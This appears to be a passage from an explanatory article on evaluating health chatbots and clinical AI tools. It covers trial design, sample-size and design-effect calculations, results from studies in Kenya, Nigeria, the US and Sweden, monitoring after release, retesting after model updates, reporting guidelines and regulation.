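A trial needs a comparison group that gets what people would otherwise use. For the night-time chatbot, this might be a search engine, a health website or a nurse on the phone. The chatbot could more easily beat no help at all, but the service would learn little from that result. A hospital thinking of buying a tool for clinicians learns more from comparing physicians who have it with physicians who don't than from comparing the AI alone with a physician, as some researchers do.

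Researchers then have to choose whom to randomise. People who use a chatbot alone at home can be randomised individually. But a clinician who learns something from an AI tool will still know it when treating the next patient, who may be in the comparison group. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues therefore tested AI Consult at Penda by randomising 103 clinical officers, who provide much of Kenya's primary care. Officers in the two groups still worked in the same clinics and could discuss cases, which may have made the groups more alike. Randomising whole clinics would have reduced this problem, but Penda had only 16.

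The main outcome should matter to patients and be common enough to measure. Agweyu and colleagues chose treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, unexpectedly needed more advanced care, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and physicians who did not know which group the patient was in judged each reported event. The night-time service could similarly ask clinicians to review each caller's full record afterwards and judge whether the caller got the right level of care in time.

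Researchers need a separate plan for tracking harms, which may be too rare to affect the main outcome. Researchers in the Kenyan trial had to report every serious event to an independent safety board within 48 hours. The board reviewed the data after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend stopping the trial. A trial of a triage chatbot should also contact people who never sought care, because the chatbot may have wrongly reassured them.

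Researchers should name the important subgroups before the trial starts and treat the subgroup results with caution. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting an effect overall has only about a 29% chance of detecting the same effect in a subgroup that makes up a quarter of participants. A service that needs to know whether its chatbot works for people over 75 has to recruit more of them.

Preregistration means publicly recording a study's plan before anyone sees the results. It helps even when the plan goes wrong, as it did in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026). Physicians in the study compared two care plans for each patient, one from before a health worker received AI advice and one from after. For almost four weeks, a software error meant that the physicians always read the earlier care plan first. They tended to judge whichever plan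 they read first more harshly, so the error favoured the AI. When the researchers discovered the error, they registered a decision to exclude the affected visits from the analysis of physicians' ratings, which left 491 of 660 visits. Readers can therefore be more confident that the researchers did not drop those visits because of the results.

### How many people a trial needs

Suppose 43% of people choose the right level of care without the chatbot, about the same as in the Oxford trial, and the service hopes to raise this to 50%. The number of people needed in each group is approximately

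n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.43 and p₂ is 0.50. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. The formula gives about 793 people per group. Because it divides by the square of the difference, detecting a rise half as large, to 46.5%, would take about 3,160 per group.

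Clinicians make the calculation harder. If each clinician in the trial sees 20 patients, those patients' results will tend to be alike, because some clinicians are better than others. Each extra patient of the same clinician therefore adds less information than a patient of a new one. Researchers multiply the sample by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here, m is the number of patients per clinician, and ρ is the correlation between outcomes for patients of the same clinician. With 20 patients per clinician and a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1.95, so the trial needs about 1,546 patients, or 78 clinicians, per group.

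Adding patients can't fully make up for having too few clinicians. If each clinician saw 100 patients, the trial would still need 48 clinicians per group, and the total number of patients would triple. The trial needs at least 40 clinicians per group, however many patients each one sees, so a hospital with 30 doctors can't run it alone.

### Five studies, compared by outcome

Whether an AI system appears to work can depend on which outcome researchers choose to measure. The four clinic studies introduced earlier all tested LLMs. The fifth, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), tested an AI system that reads breast scans. The last column of the table gives the results most closely related to patients' health.

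| Study | Comparison | More favourable result | Result closer to patients' health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abaluck and colleagues, Nigeria | The same health worker's plan before AI advice | Health workers said the AI improved care in 95% of visits | No significant increase in cases of three common conditions found |
| Korom and colleagues, Kenya | Clinicians without the tool | 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the notes | 3.8% of patients not feeling better, against 4.3% (not significant) |
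| Agweyu and colleagues, Kenya | Clinicians without the tool | Better notes, diagnoses and treatment plans | Treatment failure in 2.2%, against 2.0% (not significant) |
| Brodeur and colleagues, US | None | Right diagnosis on the AI's list for 90% of patients | No comparison possible |
| Gommers and colleagues, Sweden | Two radiologists without AI | 80.5% of cancers detected at screening, against 73.8% | 12% fewer cancers between screenings (not significant) |

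### Advice that health workers liked

In the Nigerian study, community health workers at two clinics examined patients and wrote care plans, then revised them after reading an LLM's feedback. A physician on site independently examined and treated the same patients, so the LLM's advice never affected anyone's care. This let the researchers test the LLM on real patients at little risk.

The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and their diagnoses for 41%. Yet the physicians found a mistake in about 64% of the original plans and in almost as many of the revised ones. The revised plans omitted a needed medicine slightly less often but included more useless tests.

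Laboratory tests for malaria, urinary infections and anaemia provided a check independent of anyone's opinion. After receiving the AI's advice, health workers ordered fewer unnecessary malaria tests but more unnecessary tests for the other two conditions. They missed about as many cases as before. The physicians also failed to test for most of the urinary infections and cases of anaemia, so agreement with them would have been an imperfect measure of good care.

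Three academic doctors then reviewed the notes of 59 patients, with two judging each case. The share of plans in which they found errors was 16 percentage points lower for the revised plans than for the originals. For the same patients, the on-site physicians found a drop of only 4 points, which could easily be chance. The academics may have understood long-term risks better, particularly for patients with high blood pressure. The on-site physicians had met the patients and may have known which treatments the patients were unlikely to keep up. Either way, a study based only on the written notes would have reported a clear success.

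Health workers followed about a third of the AI's recommendations, and were only slightly better than chance at picking those that brought their plan closer to the physician's. This gives little support to the common assurance that a human will catch the AI's mistakes. But the study took place in two private clinics, and the health workers saw many patients they would normally have referred. The result may not apply to physicians, who are better trained to judge the advice.

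### Better notes in Kenya

The first Penda study covered 39,849 visits. Physicians read the notes from 5,666 of them without knowing which clinicians had AI Consult, and the study's estimates imply one fewer treatment error for about every 14 visits. But the tool prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, which can make the same care look better. OpenAI also funded the study, took part in the analysis and selected the physicians. Fewer than 39% of patients answered the follow-up call, so the results on how patients felt are also uncertain.

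The randomised trial by Agweyu and colleagues had a different funder, the Gates Foundation, and lost very few patients to follow-up. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment reversed the direction of the result, probably because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic had 585 control patients and 90 AI patients, while another had 401 control patients and 1,088 AI patients.

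The researchers designed the trial to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%, a very large effect. The effect they estimated from the results was about half that, five fewer failures per 1,000 patients. With the same design effect of 1.5, a trial with 80% power to detect a fall from 2% to 1.5% would need about 16,000 patients per group. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but the trial can't exclude a small one. Detecting a modest difference in hospital admissions or deaths would take more than 100,000 patients.

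The effect may have been small partly because many of these patients would have recovered anyway. Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, says in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that better clinical reasoning may change outcomes only slightly in primary care. Clinicians also often ignored good advice. Experts judged 92% of a sample of 1,000 red alerts to be mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians fully followed the advice in only about 20% of these cases, and the experts considered their response unjustified in 72%.

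Individual cases can be much more persuasive, but they can't show how often a tool helps or how often a wrong alert misleads a clinician. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer who heard a whooshing sound in an infant's chest. She says she would have sent the child home if AI Consult had not checked her work. A specialist confirmed a heart defect. The tool may well have helped this child, and a trial that counts failures within two weeks could miss such a benefit.

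### Cancers found and cancers missed

The Swedish researchers randomised almost 106,000 women between April 2021 and December 2022. According to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, the AI sorted the scans into those one radiologist would read and those that needed two. In the control group, two radiologists read every scan. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings. Some of these are cancers that the screening missed.

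HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or about 82 and 93 cancers. With so few cases, the results are compatible with anything from about 35% fewer interval cancers with AI to 18% more.

This was still a success by the trial's own standard. Because the AI saves radiologists' time, the researchers had set out to show only that AI-supported screening was not meaningfully worse than screening by two radiologists. This is called a non-inferiority trial, and it needs a limit, set in advance, on how much worse the new method may be.

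The improvement in detection is statistically clearer but harder to interpret. The published percentages imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, a difference of 76, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers with AI. Without AI, some of the remaining extra cancers might have been found at the next screening, when treatment could have been harder, and some might never have caused illness. The detection rate alone therefore can't show how many women benefited. epocrates reports that 98.5% of women without cancer were cleared in both groups, so the extra detection did not come with more false alarms.

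### Limits and incidents after release

Even a successful trial is too small to find rare harms, so the service has to keep checking after release. It should decide beforehand which results would trigger an investigation and which would make it switch the chatbot off, because managers may be tempted to explain away bad results once the chatbot is popular.

A single limit is not enough. Suppose the service has agreed that the chatbot may undertriage at most 15% of emergencies, and the service can check about 100 emergencies a month. If the true rate is 13%, the monthly figure will exceed 15% by chance about one month in five. The service could investigate when the figure exceeds 15%, and suspend the chatbot if it passes a higher limit or stays above 15% for two months in a row. A death that may be connected to the chatbot's advice should lead to an immediate review, whatever the monthly figure.

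The service also needs to find emergencies that the chatbot missed. If the chatbot tells someone to rest and they go to hospital the next day, the conversation log won't show the hospital visit. Follow-up calls and hospital records can show it, if patients consent. Staff and patients need an easy way to report problems, and someone outside the team that runs the chatbot should investigate them.

Incident reports will miss some harms. Penda's safety reports during its first study contained no case in which AI Consult's advice had caused harm. In the later trial, independent reviewers attributed none of the 33 serious events to the tool. Reviewers should also check what the AI failed to ask or say, because a missing warning is harder to recognise than a dangerous instruction.

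### Retesting after an update

A newer model can perform better than its predecessor on average but worse at the most important task. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots could judge the urgency of 112 invented psychiatric cases. The table compares the results of an older and a newer model in each of four model families.

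| Model family | Change in overall accuracy | Change in emergencies recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | −5.4 points | +7.1 points |
| Gemini Pro | +25.0 points | −3.6 points |
| GPT-5 | −2.7 points | No change |
| Grok | +6.8 points | +4.2 points |

The test had only 28 emergency cases, so a change of 3.6 points means one more missed emergency, which is not enough to conclude that the newer Gemini is more dangerous. But a service that looked only at the 25-point gain would not have noticed that it needed to test more emergencies.

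The service should use a fixed version of the model where it can, as McKinney and colleagues recommend for evaluations, and find out how long the developer will keep it available. In the psychiatric study, two Grok models became unavailable before the researchers could repeat six failed runs. Before switching to a new model, the service can run it on recent messages without showing patients the answers, and compare them with the old model's. A change to the chatbot's instructions needs the same check, since it can alter the advice as much as a new model can.

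### Reporting standards

Reporting guidelines list what readers need to know to judge a study, and different ones suit different stages. TRIPOD-LLM covers studies that develop or evaluate LLMs, including benchmark tests. Weilnhammer and colleagues followed it and published their exact prompts and the dates they ran each model. CHART covers studies of chatbots that give health advice. DECIDE-AI, from 2022, is for small early studies of AI that supports decisions in live clinical care. Researchers using it should describe how people used the system and what went wrong. CONSORT-AI, from 2020, covers randomised trials. Researchers using it should report the version of the AI, how people worked with it and an analysis of its errors.

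Agweyu and colleagues used CONSORT-AI and reported that a configuration error had briefly given some control clinicians access to the AI. Readers would want to know this when interpreting similar results in the two groups. Brodeur and colleagues followed TRIPOD-LLM, but their study still had no control group.

### What regulators require

Whether a health chatbot needs a regulator's approval depends largely on its intended use. In the US, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that advises health professionals, if they can review the basis for its recommendations themselves. The exemption does not cover software that advises patients. A chatbot sold to diagnose or treat disease may therefore need clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), while one sold to provide general information may not, even if people ask both the same questions.

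US law also partly addresses the problem of updates. The maker of an AI medical device can ask the FDA to approve a plan for future changes, including how it will test them. It can then make those changes without a new application each time.

A product on the market may not have passed a test like those in the six stages. The EU's AI Act sets extra duties for high-risk AI systems, but an amendment has postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). The EU's medical device rules still apply. In Kenya, the medical device regulator decided that AI Consult was outside its remit, so ethics committees and other authorities approved the trial.

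Utah is testing AI prescribing in stages. Since 5 October 2026, a state-approved pilot has let an AI system from Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026). The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a physician reviews the decisions afterwards. After that, a physician reviews only a weekly sample.

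If physicians catch every mistake and find no harmful prescription among the first 100 patients, the true rate could still be up to 3%. After 500 patients with none found, the limit falls to 0.6%. That may be acceptable for acne creams, which rarely cause serious harm, but not for advice about chest pain. The number of patients alone is a weak reason to loosen checks. It would be safer to also require that physicians have changed very few prescriptions. The pilot as described has no comparison group, so even a perfect record would not show that the AI treats acne better than a doctor does.

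### Are trials too slow for changing models?

Developers can reasonably object that a system may be obsolete by the time its trial results appear. PATH (2025), which sponsored the Kenyan trial, announced it in March 2025, and the journal accepted the paper in June 2026. By then, much stronger models had replaced GPT-4o. Agweyu and colleagues call their result a "temporal benchmark" rather than a lasting estimate of what AI can do.

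But treating patients took up little of that time. The researchers recruited all 9,691 patients in 12 weeks and followed each for two weeks. They submitted the paper five months after recruitment ended, and the journal took almost six more months to accept it. Publishing the main result before peer review would have avoided much of the delay. The Swedish trial had a better reason to be slow. Cancers can take up to two years to appear between screenings, and no change in publishing could shorten that wait.

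Trials also measure things that a new model may not change. A stronger model would not necessarily persuade Penda's clinicians to act on its alerts. In Nigeria, the researchers also gave the LLM the symptoms that the physicians had recorded, which were more informative than the health workers' notes. Its feedback improved, but only enough to close a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the physicians'. Still, whatever its result, a trial of an old model doesn't prove that a new one is either safe or useless.

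The service can't run a full trial for every update. After a small change, it can repeat the first two stages. It should consider a new trial when the chatbot starts to advise different patients, gets a new task or talks to people in a noticeably different way.

It could also randomise people as part of normal operation, by giving a major new version to a random half of those who agree to take part. The service has about 960 conversations a week. If a fifth of them were with new people who agreed, it would take about eight weeks to recruit the 1,586 people needed to detect a rise from 43% to 50% in correct choices. Two versions of the same chatbot will often differ by less than that, and a comparison this small would provide little evidence about rare harms. But it would show, while the new version was still in use, whether the update had made people's decisions much better or much worse.
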